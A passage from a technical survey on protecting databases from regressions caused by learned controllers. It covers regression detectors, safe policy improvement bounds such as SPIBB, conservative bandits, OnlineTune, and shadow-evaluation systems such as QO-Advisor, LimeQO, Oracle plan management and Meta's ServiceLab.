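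In the film query, the optimizer estimates one matching person, but the true number is 2,000, so f = 2,000 and g = 1. Suppose reading `person` takes 1 unit of work, reading `role` takes 36, and matching the rows takes 0.1 for a hash join and almost nothing for a nested loop. The optimizer's original estimates are 37.1 for the hash join and 37 for the nested loop, so it would switch to the nested loop. After recosting, the estimates are 1 + 36 + 2,000 × 0.1 = 237 for the hash join and 1 + 2,000 × 36 = 72,001 for the nested loop. The detector issues a warning, and the database keeps the hash join.

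Recosting works because the same number of people meet the conditions whichever plan is used, so a count from the old plan applies to the new one even though the new plan has never run. Underestimating the number of rows on the left does far more harm to a nested loop than to a hash join, because only the nested loop repeats its work on the right-hand table for every left-hand row. The formula accounts for this difference, so the detector doesn't have to learn it from examples.

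When recosting can correct both plans, it avoids the problem that IBM's LEO project had, where the estimated costs of untried plans were too low. If the detector can't match the new join's inputs, the problem returns, because the detector may raise the estimated cost of the old plan but not the new one, and so miss a regression. If it can correct the new join but finds no equivalent join in the old plan, it may falsely predict a regression.

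The hand-built detector usually did much better than AMA. These two workloads show the percentage reduction in total time:

| Workload and setting | No detector | AMA | Hand-built detector | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join Order Benchmark, one-shot | 33% | 40% | 53% | 59% |
| A customer workload (Real-RE), incremental | 14.3% | 15.3% | 41.5% | 41.8% |

However, AMA beat it on one customer workload in one-shot tuning. For the customer with the eight disastrous plan changes, the default thresholds worked significantly worse than the best ones, which Wu and colleagues could find only by trying many combinations.

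The comparison also somewhat favors the hand-built detector, because Wu and colleagues tested it on the same one-shot and incremental data they had used to identify the nested-loop pattern. Each neural detector was tested on a workload missing from its training. They also checked for the pattern on PostgreSQL with the four benchmarks. In most cases, 60–100% of the regressions there involved a new, expensive nested loop, so the pattern isn't specific to SQL Server. This check didn't measure how well the detector works on PostgreSQL.

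The detector covers only one pattern, and Wu and colleagues expect other databases to have regressions missing from their list. The detector also needs true row counts from the old plan, which are available for recurring jobs but not for a query that has never run.

### Does the gate fail when the controller does?

A learned gate may be least reliable on the same unfamiliar inputs that mislead the controller. Suppose the detector that catches 80% of regressions was tested on last year's workload. The workload then shifts, the controller's severe regressions rise from 50 to 200 per 1,000 changes, and the detector now catches only 10% of them. The number of missed regressions rises from 10 to 180 per 1,000 changes. Detection can fall this far, as shown by the neural detectors that caught nothing on new databases.

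Comparing two plans seems easier than predicting how long either will take, as defenders of learned gates argue, but learned comparisons are still too unreliable to depend on. Lero's results support the argument to some extent. However, PerfGuard compares plans and was barely better than chance at predicting the direction of change on SCOPE. The neural detectors that failed on new databases also worked from the difference between two plans.

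A gate only has to recognize that a prediction is unreliable, which takes less knowledge than making a good prediction. Kepler's fallback and Eraser's filter support this. But both were tested under limited conditions, and both can miss a case that looks familiar but behaves differently.

A gate can also use information that the controller didn't have. The hand-built detector worked well because it used measured row counts, while the optimizer and the neural detectors relied on estimates. The evidence is limited to index changes, but it suggests engineers should look for new measurements before they build a second model from the same data.

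Even a good gate is more likely to let a harmful plan through if the controller keeps proposing alternatives. If the gate has an independent 20% chance of missing each harmful plan, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or by testing plans that pass the gate before deploying them.

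## Conservative policy improvement

A gate accepts or rejects one change at a time, and its designers can usually report only how well it performed in tests. Research on *safe policy improvement* aims to prove that, with a stated probability, the new policy's expected return is no more than a stated margin below the baseline's. Expected return is an average, so even a valid guarantee allows severe regressions in some cases.

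The theory describes a controller in terms of states and actions. A *state* is the situation in which the controller decides, such as the type of job and the load on the cluster. An *action* is one of its options, such as running the job with 100, 200 or 400 workers. A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. Each action earns a reward, for example minus the number of minutes the job takes, and leads to a new state. The *return* adds up the rewards, discounting later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

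return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *expected return* ρ(π) is the average return under π. With γ = 0.95, the next 20 or so decisions matter most. Choosing hints for separate queries is an easy case because each choice affects little beyond its own query. Choosing indexes, setting knobs and scheduling are harder because one decision changes the conditions for the next.

### Small steps and lower bounds

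In 2002, Kakade and Langford proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which moves only part of the way to a policy π′ that looks better:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π_old(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

The evidence for π′ comes from states that the old policy visits, but new actions may lead to other states. For a small α, the predicted gain is proportional to α, while the possible harm from several new actions in a row grows with α². If the gain is 10α and the harm is at most 40α², any α between 0 and 0.25 guarantees an improvement, and the largest guaranteed improvement is 0.625, at α = 0.125.

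Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that this method needs access to the real environment and a way to restart it from chosen states. Nobody can restart a customer's database from an arbitrary past moment, so most later methods learn from logs.

Thomas and colleagues introduced a log-based method in 2015, *high-confidence policy improvement*. It reweights each logged sequence of decisions by how much more often the new policy would have produced it:

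weight = π_new(a₀|s₀)/π_old(a₀|s₀) × π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × …

If the baseline gave a job 400 workers 10% of the time and the new policy would do so 50% of the time, each logged case with 400 workers counts five times. The weighted average of the logged returns estimates the new policy's expected return. Engineers then calculate a lower confidence bound on that estimate and deploy the policy only if the bound is at least as high as the baseline's performance.

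After ten such decisions, the weight is 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, so a single logged sequence can dominate the estimate. The data needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the method suits one-off choices such as hints much better than long sequences.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues' own method, *SPIBB* (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), changes the baseline only where the log contains enough evidence:

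1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the log.
2. Estimate the rewards and the chances of reaching each next state from the same log.
3. Mark every pair whose count does not exceed a threshold N. For these pairs, copy the baseline's probability.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated return.
5. Recalculate the returns under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

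Suppose the log contains 50 visits to one state and the threshold is 12:

| Action | Baseline probability | Count | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers | 0.5 | 25 | −12 | 0 |
| 200 workers | 0.3 | 15 | −9 | 0.8 |
| 400 workers | 0.2 | 10 | −5 | 0.2 |

An ordinary learning algorithm would always choose 400 workers, which looks best. SPIBB keeps that action's probability at 0.2 because ten runs are too few, and gives the other 0.8 to the better of the two well-sampled actions. This limits the optimizer's curse, since a poorly sampled action can't gain probability from a lucky estimate. A variant lets the policy use a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. This variant performed better in most of the tests but has no proof of safety.

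Most tuned heuristics always make the same choice in the same state, which causes a problem that this example doesn't show. If the baseline always uses 100 workers, the log has no data on 200 or 400, so SPIBB keeps both at their baseline probability of zero and returns the baseline unchanged. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) had this problem with a hand-written policy in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, so they made the policy act at random 10% of the time. An engineer would have to either do the same on live work, accepting some regressions to collect the data, or get the data from test runs.

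Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB by generating 100,000 data sets on a small grid where moves sometimes go in an unintended direction. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, even from large data sets, because some actions appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, apart from slight losses with low thresholds and very little data. In another test, on randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, ordinary learning did best and SPIBB was too cautious on small data sets. When the baseline was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A query optimizer with decades of patches is probably closer to the nearly optimal baseline.

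### How loose the guarantee is

Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π_new) ≥ ρ(π_baseline) − ζ

where the allowed loss ζ is

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × |S| × |A| × 2^|S| ÷ δ) ) − G

V_max is the largest size a return can have, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, N is the threshold from step 3, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. G is the new policy's improvement in the model estimated from the log.

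Scholl and colleagues worked with a benchmark called Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. It has 25 states and 5 actions, γ is 0.95 and V_max is about 20. Returns lie between 0 and 80, the hand-written baseline averages 29.8, and the best possible policy averages 43.1. The threshold that performed best for SPIBB was 7 visits. With δ = 0.05, the first term of ζ is then

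4 × 20 ÷ 0.05 × √(2/7 × 25.8) ≈ 4,350

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the new policy will score no more than about 4,350 points below the baseline. This rules nothing out, because the baseline scores 30 and scores cannot fall below 0. Scholl and colleagues calculated that reducing the allowed loss to 8 points would require a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per pair. Reducing it to 1 point would require 64 times as many, about 117 million.

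Later proofs have reduced these numbers, but they are still far too large. The original formula includes the term 2^|S| because any action might lead to any state. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) removed that term in *More for Less* by treating each many-way outcome as a chain of two-way outcomes. For a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, a V_max of 1 and an allowed loss of 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million visits per pair. Their tighter bounds still require over 10 million, which would take more than 36 years to collect at 300,000 jobs a day spread evenly over the 400 pairs.

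In practice, researchers choose the threshold by experiment. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used thresholds of 3 to 7. At such thresholds, SPIBB's good test results support a sensible rule of thumb, which is to keep the baseline policy's behavior for actions that have barely been tried, but the theorem adds almost no further assurance.

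### Variants of SPIBB

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt: one more visit can free an action completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget for each state:

Σₐ e(s,a) × |π_new(a|s) − π_baseline(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is the uncertainty about an action, which shrinks as the action's count grows. With a budget of 0.1, the policy could move half its probability between two actions with an uncertainty of 0.1 each. If the receiving action had an uncertainty of 0.5, the policy could move only a sixth.

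This soft version did better than SPIBB in tests, but its main safety proof relied on an assumption about how uncertainty changes from one step to the next. Scholl and colleagues showed that the assumption can fail whatever the discount factor. They repaired the algorithm and tested it on the Wet Chicken benchmark with an allowed loss of 8 points. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, but the algorithm learned slowly. Its worst 1% of runs averaged 29.6 after 5,000 recorded steps, compared with a baseline of 29.5. After a million steps they averaged 32.1 or 35.4, depending on the error formula.

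All these methods need the baseline's probabilities, which may be unknown when the baseline is a mixture of software versions and administrators' habits. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) estimates the probabilities from the log.

More recent work tries to learn more from each record. If a disk is equally likely to stall whichever job is using it, records from all jobs can help estimate that one probability. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records this way when engineers know which probabilities are equal. On two of their benchmarks, this cut the data needed by more than a factor of 100. However, one wrong estimate then affects many decisions, and on three benchmarks the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. These losses stayed within the guarantee,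 but the guarantee allowed a loss of about 2,895 on one of those benchmarks. Raising the threshold reduced the losses and kept much of the reduction in data.

### Exploring on a budget

A controller that learns on live work has to limit its losses while it is still learning. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied a company that wants to try new strategies without letting its revenue fall below a fixed baseline at any time. A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice in which the learner sees only the result of the option it picked. The usual conservative constraint is that, after every round t,

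total reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × t × baseline reward per round

An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The controller checks whether the total would stay above the limit even if the action went as badly as the evidence allows. If not, it plays the baseline. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes these baseline rounds as building a budget for exploration. If the baseline earns 10 per round and α is 0.1, each baseline round adds 1 to the budget. An untried action that might earn nothing could use up 9, so the controller can try it after nine baseline rounds.

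The budget never expires, so a long record of good service would allow a very long outage. After 100,000 baseline rounds, the controller could earn nothing for 11,111 rounds in a row without breaking the constraint.

Stricter versions close this gap in different ways. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the controller actually receives, where earlier work had limited only their expected value, but it still adds them up over time. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action to have an expected reward of at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. Earlier gains then can't offset a bad choice, but the controller can try a new action only if it can infer from similar ones that the action is good enough. That paper assumes that rewards depend linearly on an action's known features,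 which isn't true of query plans such as the film query's nested loop.

### OnlineTune

OnlineTune applies a per-trial limit to a live database. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Dynamic and Safe Configuration Tuning for Cloud Databases*, built it at Alibaba and Peking University to tune knobs without a copy of the database. Every three minutes it takes these steps:

1. It describes the current conditions, including how fast queries arrive, what kinds they are and how many rows the optimizer expects them to read.
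2. A Gaussian process, fitted to earlier trials under similar conditions, predicts the performance μ of each candidate setting and the uncertainty σ of that prediction.
3. OnlineTune keeps only candidates whose lower bound, μ − βσ, exceeds a safety threshold τ. The threshold is the performance of the default settings, and β controls the degree of caution.
4. It removes candidates that break expert rules, such as a limit on total memory.
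5. It usually picks the remaining candidate with the highest upper bound, μ + βσ. Sometimes it picks an uncertain one at the edge of the safe set, to learn whether the set can grow.

Suppose the default handles 1,000 transactions a second and β is 2. Setting A is predicted to handle 1,100 with an uncertainty of 30, so its lower bound is 1,040 and it passes. Setting B is predicted to handle 1,300 with an uncertainty of 200, so its lower bound is 900 and it fails. OtterTune's scoring rule, which rewards uncertainty, would rank B higher.

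OnlineTune also searches close to the best setting found so far, at first within about 5% of each knob's range. It doubles this distance after a run of successes and halves it after a run of failures. The expert rules can also be wrong, so when the model repeatedly recommends a setting that a rule forbids, OnlineTune ignores only that rule and tries the setting. If such trials keep being safe, it relaxes the rule. Engineers can make some rules harder to override than others, which seems essential for any rule that prevents a crash.

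Zhang, Tan and colleagues tuned 40 knobs of a MySQL database while the workload changed, and counted a trial as unsafe if it performed worse than administrators' default settings. Over 400 trials, tuners designed for offline use made unsafe choices 22.2% to 97.8% of the time and caused several system failures. Their tuner, OnlineTune, caused no failures and made 91.0% to 99.5% fewer unsafe choices. A 91% cut to the 22.2% rate would still leave about eight unsafe trials in 400. With OnlineTune, the database also did 16% to 22% more work than under the default settings, or finished its work that much faster.

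Most of its unsafe trials happened under new conditions. When the workload switched from short transactions to long analytical queries, several settings had latency slightly above the limit. On a recorded six-hour customer workload, several early trials were unsafe, but all stayed within 10% of the default's performance.

Removing either safeguard led to more unsafe trials, and removing the model's lower bound did far more harm than removing the expert rules. The rules still prevented an error that the model was bound to make. For one MySQL setting, which limits how many threads can run at once, 0 means "no limit". The model assumes that neighboring values behave alike, so it rated a limit of 1 almost as highly as 0, although a limit of 1 leaves the database with too little processing power. An expert rule excluded such low values.

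These are strong results for tuning a live system, but the threshold applies to the whole database over three minutes. A setting can raise total throughput and pass the test while making one query a hundred times slower.

### Do the premises hold?

OnlineTune's lower bound and SPIBB's theorem both depend on assumptions that an operations team would have to check.

A query template that runs 100,000 times provides plenty of records for choosing among a few options, at least by the thresholds researchers use in practice. But the proofs treat the records for each state-action pair as independent samples, and runs of a recurring job often aren't independent. If 1,000 runs all happened on one quiet weekend, they provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would.

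SPIBB assumes a stable environment. If a table grows tenfold, the old counts stay high while the estimates behind them become wrong. SPIBB would still treat those estimates as reliable and change the baseline based on them. Adding table size to the state description helps, but also splits the data among more states, so fewer state-action pairs pass the count threshold. OnlineTune handles changing workloads and data by including them in its model, and can start a new tuning task when the hardware changes.

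Conservative policy improvement also needs a correct reward, because a policy that minimizes running time may double the number of machines. *SNPL* (2025) requires improvement on several measures. It considers only policies whose lower confidence bounds pass on every measure, and returns the baseline if there are none. It also adds random noise when selecting candidates, and corrects the bounds for using the same data to choose and test the policy. Without such a correction, the optimizer's curse would make the bounds too optimistic. No correction can help if the log is misleading, as when a time limit hides how slow the worst plans are.

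Conservative policy improvement depends on a known and acceptable baseline. OnlineTune assumes that someone can measure or predict the default settings' performance for any workload, and that at least one safe setting is known at the start. SPIBB's proof assumes that the baseline produced the log, but on SCOPE, users' handwritten hints make the log a mixture of policies. Galesloot and colleagues object that SPIBB copies the baseline wherever data are scarce, so if the baseline is dangerous in rare situations, the new policy will be too.

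### Average return and rare disasters

Even if all four premises hold and the allowed loss is only one minute per job on average, one job in 10,000 could take an extra 10,000 minutes, almost a week, if the others stayed the same. If the others got faster, the delay could be even longer. The guarantee also holds for each update only with probability 1 − δ, so a team that retrains weekly with δ = 0.05 could see up to 2.6 updates a year, on average, that violate it.

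A team could instead bound a quantile, for example by requiring that 99% of jobs finish within 12 minutes, but that places no limit on the last 1%. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, covers those jobs as well. The 1% CVaR is the average outcome over the worst 1% of cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 ten-minute jobs, ten took 100 minutes each under the learned controller, so its 1% CVaR is 100 minutes, compared with 10 for the baseline. Its 5% CVaR, which averages those ten jobs with 40 eight-minute ones, is 26.4 minutes.

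CVaR is still an average over the tail. At 300,000 jobs a day, the worst 1% is 3,000 jobs. If their average must not exceed 20 minutes, 2,999 of them could take 10 minutes each and the last one could take nearly three weeks. The estimate also depends on few records, since only one in a hundred contributes to it.

The papers on SPIBB report CVaR too, but they calculate it over repeated training runs, scoring each run by the average return of the policy it produces. A good 1% CVaR therefore means that training rarely produces a policy that is bad on average, but it doesn't measure how often a good policy has a disastrous case.

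Galesloot and colleagues come closer to what an operator needs by limiting the probability of disaster directly. Their method requires a list of unsafe states and of the transitions that are possible. From the log, it calculates a range for the probability of each transition, with a margin on either side of

√( ln(2/δ′) ÷ 2n )

where n is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ′ is the accepted chance of error for that transition. It then takes the worst case within these ranges and removes every action that could lead to an unsafe state with more than a set probability. The remaining actions form a *shield*, which also restricts the baseline. In a maze with two moving ghosts, the worst ten of 1,000 training runs with the shield did better than the average run without it, for every size of data set.

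The set probability was 1% in the maze and 20% in the other three benchmarks, much too high for a production database. With δ′ = 0.001, a thousand records give a margin of about 6 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 1 in 10,000 would take 380 million records. Much of that requirement comes from a general-purpose formula that Galesloot and colleagues chose for its simplicity. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, about 69,000 clean runs would support the same limit with the same confidence. That many runs is feasible for a frequent query but impractical for a job that runs once a night.

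Logged data can't guarantee a maximum loss for each job, whatever the controller chooses, because the worst outcome may not have happened yet. Engineers have to build that limit into the system, for example by switching to the baseline when a run takes too long.

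## Shadow evaluation before a change goes live

Engineers can also check a learned change by running a job both with and without it. In *shadow evaluation*, they do this on copied, replayed or pre-production work, so a disastrous plan wastes machine time but doesn't delay any user.

### What each kind of test can observe

*ServiceLab* (Chow, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the platform Meta uses to test changes this way across about a thousand services and machine-learning models. Most of the changes are engineers' edits to code and settings, but the problem of finding a slowdown before users do is the same.

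Most services on the platform use *replay*, in which Meta records a sample of real requests and later sends them to the old and new versions side by side. The service that ranks news feeds uses a *parallel run*, in which a separate program copies live requests to a test version and discards its answers. Some services, such as MySQL databases, are too complex for the platform. Their engineers build a special test environment or use a *canary*, putting the new code on a few live servers and comparing them with the rest. Users receive the canary's results, so a canary is a small live rollout, not shadow evaluation. Microsoft's *flighting* is a *pre-production A/B test* that re-runs whole production jobs under the old and new settings.

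| Test | What runs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded requests | Both versions on the same requests, as often as needed | Kinds of request that are newer than the recording |
| Parallel run | Copies of live requests | Performance on today's mix of work | How users react to the new version's answers |
| Pre-production A/B test | Whole jobs, under both settings | A job's full running time and resource use | Competition with production jobs, and jobs the test environment can't run |
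| Canary | Live requests on a few servers | Real conditions, including changes to stored data | Effects that appear only when every server has changed |

A canary comes closest to real conditions, but it can hide effects on shared systems. If a new version doubles the reads that each server sends to a shared database, a canary on 1% of servers adds only 1% to the database's load, while the full rollout doubles it. ServiceLab can catch such an increase earlier on FrontFaaS, the platform that handles most of Meta's user-facing traffic, because it counts the reads that each type of user request sends to the main social database.

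### QO-Advisor's daily pipeline

QO-Advisor, the hint system for SCOPE, combines a learned controller with flighting. Zhang and colleagues describe a pipeline that runs once a day:

1. It takes the records of one day's jobs, which are available about three days later, and finds each recurring job's span, the optimizer rules that can change its plan. About a third of jobs have no such rules and drop out.
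2. A *contextual bandit*, a bandit learner that sees a description of each case before it chooses, proposes at most one rule change per job. With ten rules in the span, it has 11 options, including no change.
3. The SCOPE optimizer recompiles the job with the proposed change. QO-Advisor drops the change if this produces no valid plan or doesn't lower the estimated cost.
4. QO-Advisor flights one randomly chosen job per template, starting with the lowest estimated costs, until a time budget runs out. No flight may last more than 24 hours.
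5. A linear model uses the flight's results to predict how the change will affect the job's resource use. The change passes only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.
6. QO-Advisor gives the accepted hints to the SCOPE optimizer, which applies them to every later job with the same template.

The bandit learns from estimated costs because running enough jobs to learn from real times would be too expensive. Its reward is the old estimated cost divided by the new one, capped at 2 so that extreme estimates don't dominate. It first learns from randomly chosen rule changes, then acts on what it learned. On one day's jobs, it found a plan with a lower estimated cost for 34.5% of them, compared with 10.6% for random choice. The most useful description of a job was the list of rules in its span.

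Estimated costs predict real performance poorly, so the bandit mainly selects which changes to test. The flight and the linear model provide the protection against regressions. The limit of one rule change also helps after deployment, because an engineer who receives a complaint can see which rule to restore. Zhang and colleagues found debugging almost impossible with the earlier system's random combinations of changes.

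### Noise between identical runs

One flight is weak evidence because the same job's running time can vary widely between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran a set of SCOPE jobs ten times each with the default settings, which is called an *A/A test*. Running time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of jobs, and by more than 100% for a few. Resource use, measured as the total processor and input/output time across a job's workers, was steadier, varying by more than 5% for fewer than half the jobs.

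This noise made many useless changes look good. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparisons a week later, over 40% of the apparent improvements had become regressions, in both running time and resource use. Chance alone would reverse about half of them if none of the changes had any effect, so a single favorable comparison was weak evidence that a change helped.

Repeating the test reduces the margin of error, but slowly. If the measured difference between two runs has a standard deviation of σ, averaging n independent pairs of runs gives a 95% margin of error of about 2σ/√n. With σ at 10%, one pair gives a margin of 20 percentage points, 25 pairs give 4, and 400 pairs give 1. Microsoft couldn't practically run hundreds of tests for every proposed hint.

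Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a measurement that varies less. A job that runs twice on the same data with the same plan reads and writes the same amount, however busy the cluster is. Their linear model therefore has the form

predicted change in resource use = a + b × change in data read + c × change in data written

QO-Advisor predicts how much processor time a hint will save as a + b × (reduction in data read) + c × (reduction in data written). The model was trained on one week of flights, or trial runs, of randomly selected jobs and tested on the next week's. Suppose a = 0, b = 0.4 and c = 0.3. A hint that makes a job read 30% less and write 10% less has a predicted saving of 15%, so it passes. If another hint appears to save 20% in its flight but the job reads and writes as much as before, the predicted saving is zero and QO-Advisor rejects the hint. That would be a mistake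 if the hint really saved processor time, but flights are so noisy that a lucky run is a likely explanation.

### What passed the test, and what still got slower

In a test on one day's jobs, 91% of the changes that the linear model accepted did reduce resource use, and 85% reduced it by at least 10%. Zhang and colleagues then compared 70 jobs with and without their accepted hints:

| Measure | Change in total | Worst job |
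|---|---|---|
| Resource use | −14.3% | +15% |
| Running time | −8.9% | about +45% |
| Containers used | −52.8% | +10% |

Resource use rose by at most 15%, compared with up to 100% in the earlier system without validation. Running time was less well protected because the linear model didn't predict it. About a fifth of the jobs ran slower. The slowest took about 1.45 times as long, just under the 1.5 threshold that Wu and colleagues use for index changes, but a job with little time to spare could still miss its deadline.

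Zhang and colleagues warn that if even 1% of jobs regressed, customer incidents could easily overwhelm the product team. They expect hints to apply to about 5% of the distinct jobs in a workload, so 1% of jobs would regress if a fifth of those ran slower. Many of these slowdowns may be too small for customers to notice, but 70 jobs are too few to rule out rare severe ones. Even if none of the 70 doubled in running time, the true rate of doublings could still be as high as about 4%, by the rule of three.

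Based on these figures from pre-production runs, Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for this workload in November 2021. It is unclear whether the system is still in use. Tian described it in the present tense in June 2026 but gave no usage figures. In 2022 its bandit ran on Microsoft's Azure Personalizer service, which Microsoft's *Ending Support in 2026* lists as retiring on 1 October 2026. If QO-Advisor still runs, Microsoft has probably had to replace that service.

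### LimeQO: using only proven winners

QO-Advisor tests one job and applies the result to the whole template, although the template's other jobs may have different filters and data. In the film database, a nested loop might work well for people born in a small village but be disastrous for people born in Paris. LimeQO, the system in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (Yi, Tian and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by testing each exact query separately. It runs alternative plans when the database is idle or on a snapshot of it. When a user submits the query, the database uses the fastest plan measured so far, which is the default plan if nothing has beaten it. A new query always gets the default plan first.

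LimeQO keeps a table with a row for each query and a column for each of PostgreSQL's 49 hint sets. Each cell holds a running time, and most cells are blank. Filling in the whole table for a set of 3,133 film queries would take 12 days, so LimeQO has to predict which cells are worth testing. It uses *low-rank matrix completion*, a method familiar from film recommendations, which assumes that a few patterns explain most of the table. Here is an invented example:

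| Query | Default | No nested loops | No hash joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 s | 5 s | 20 s |
| B | 40 s | 20 s | ? |

Query B's known times are four times those of query A, so a reasonable guess for the blank is 80 seconds. In this example one pattern explains every row. LimeQO allows five, giving each query five numbers, q₁ to q₅, and each hint set five numbers, h₁ to h₅:

predicted time = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + q₃h₃ + q₄h₄ + q₅h₅

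It finds these numbers by fitting the queries' numbers to the known times while holding the hint sets' numbers fixed, then doing the reverse, and repeating both steps 50 times.

LimeQO chooses its next tests by the ratio

(best measured time − best predicted time) ÷ best predicted time

Suppose one query takes 60 seconds and LimeQO predicts that an untried hint would cut this to 20. The ratio of predicted time saved to predicted testing time is 40 to 20, or 2. For another query, it predicts a cut from 600 seconds to 500, a ratio of 0.2. The second hint could save more time, but testing it would take 500 seconds, so LimeQO starts with the first.

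It stops a test once the plan has run as long as the best known plan for that query. If it stops query B without hash joins at 20 seconds, the plan's full running time is at least 20 seconds. It therefore raises any prediction below 20 seconds to 20 and leaves a prediction of 80 seconds unchanged. Neo's training lacked this correction for plans that hit the time limit.

The full set of film queries takes 2.94 hours with the default plans and would take 1.02 hours with the best hint for each query. LimeQO had cut the total to 1.45 hours after 1.5 hours of testing. A version with a neural network reached 1.2 hours, but it needed about an hour of extra computation over six hours of testing, while the simpler method needed ten seconds.

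### Does "no regressions" hold when the data change?

Yi and colleagues offer a "no-regressions" guarantee as long as the data don't shift. The guarantee has a sound basis, because a wrong prediction can waste testing time but can't put an untested plan into use. It also assumes that a plan which wins in testing will win in production.

The first assumption is reasonable on a quiet server. Yi and colleagues ran every query five times with every hint and used the median. On SCOPE, where identical runs vary a lot, a plan that did better in one test could easily do worse in the next. Yi and colleagues also credit QO-Advisor with preventing all regressions when the data don't shift, but Zhang and colleagues' own results include a job that used 15% more resources.

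Yi and colleagues tested the second assumption on two snapshots of Stack Exchange data, from 2017 and 2019. The best hint changed for 1% of queries after a month, 5% after six months, 10% after a year and 21% after two years. The 2017 hints still cut total time on the 2019 data by 14%, compared with a possible 25%.

That total doesn't show how many queries ran slower than they would have with the default plan. A query whose best hint stayed the same can't have regressed, so at most 21% of the 6,191 queries did, or about 1,300. After a month, the limit is about 60 queries. Some or even most of these may have beaten the default, since an old hint can be good without being the best. But a single harmful hint could slow a dashboard that refreshes every few minutes.

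Live runs alone don't reveal this kind of failure. Once LimeQO has chosen a hint, users' queries produce new timings only for that hint, and the default's recorded time becomes outdated, so engineers have to keep re-running the default as well. When Yi and colleagues switched abruptly from the 2017 data to the 2019 data, LimeQO needed half an hour of new tests to catch up with a version that had started on the newer data. If the data grows gradually, regular retesting should keep the risk small. After a bulk load or mass deletion, engineers need to run new tests before using the old hints again.

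### Oracle's SQL plan management

Oracle applies a similar rule without machine learning. Its *SQL plan management* keeps a list of accepted plans for each managed statement. When the optimizer produces a new plan, the database normally records it but keeps using an accepted one until a test shows that the new plan is better. According to Oracle's *Evolving SQL Plans*, an automatic task runs these tests daily during a maintenance window and compares each new plan with the accepted plan that has the lowest estimated cost.

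The background tests use the input values in effect when the database recorded the plan, as Oracle's *SQL Plan Management 3 of 4 Evolving SQL Plan Baselines* explains, so a plan tested with a village as the input may later run with Paris. *Real-time SQL Plan Management in Oracle*, by Chakkappen, Ziauddin and colleagues, adds that the test session can't always reproduce the user's settings, such as security filters that Oracle adds to queries automatically. The task may also have only about 30 minutes, which is too short for long-running queries, so the queries that could lose the most time are the least likely to be tested.

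Oracle's newest version, 26ai, can instead run the new plan once on the user's own query. It then compares the plan's processor time and *buffer gets* (reads of data blocks through memory) with the past average for an older plan. This saves resources and uses the user's real settings, but it is not shadow evaluation, because the user waits for the result.

Chakkappen and colleagues collected results from 20,015 databases over five days. The new plan was worse in 190,588 of 921,820 first-time checks, about one in five. Among these, the median plan needed 3.84 times as many buffer gets as the older plan, and the worst needed 6.7 million times as many. The new plans came from an established optimizer, which is further evidence that the baseline can regress too.

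Each of those plans had to run on a live query before Oracle could reject it. The database sets no time limit on the trial, because stopping it would make the user's query fail. Real-time checking therefore prevents the second slow run but not the first, which suits a query that runs thousands of times a day better than a nightly job with a deadline. According to Oracle's *What does real-time SPM do?*, the check also requires a repeating statement with a good earlier plan.

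The older plan's average may come from different data or input values, so the comparison can be wrong. If the optimizer later proposes a rejected plan again, Oracle runs the older plan under current conditions and compares the two once more. In the five-day sample, it did this 36,017 times and changed its decision in 1,380 cases, just under 4%.

In a test on a customer's data warehouse with 2,117 statements, the background task accepted 63 plans in eight hours, while the real-time method accepted 217 in about four hours and 20 minutes of ordinary work. Oracle achieves this speed by exposing its users to the risk of a bad trial.

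### How many regressions does ServiceLab catch?

Meta tests for much smaller regressions. FrontFaaS runs on more than half a million machines, so a 0.01% increase in processor use requires more than 50 additional machines. To try to detect changes of that size, ServiceLab repeats each comparison 25 times by default, on machines with the same server type, processor design, operating-system version and data-center region. It also runs regular A/A tests to measure how much the results differ when the code is identical.

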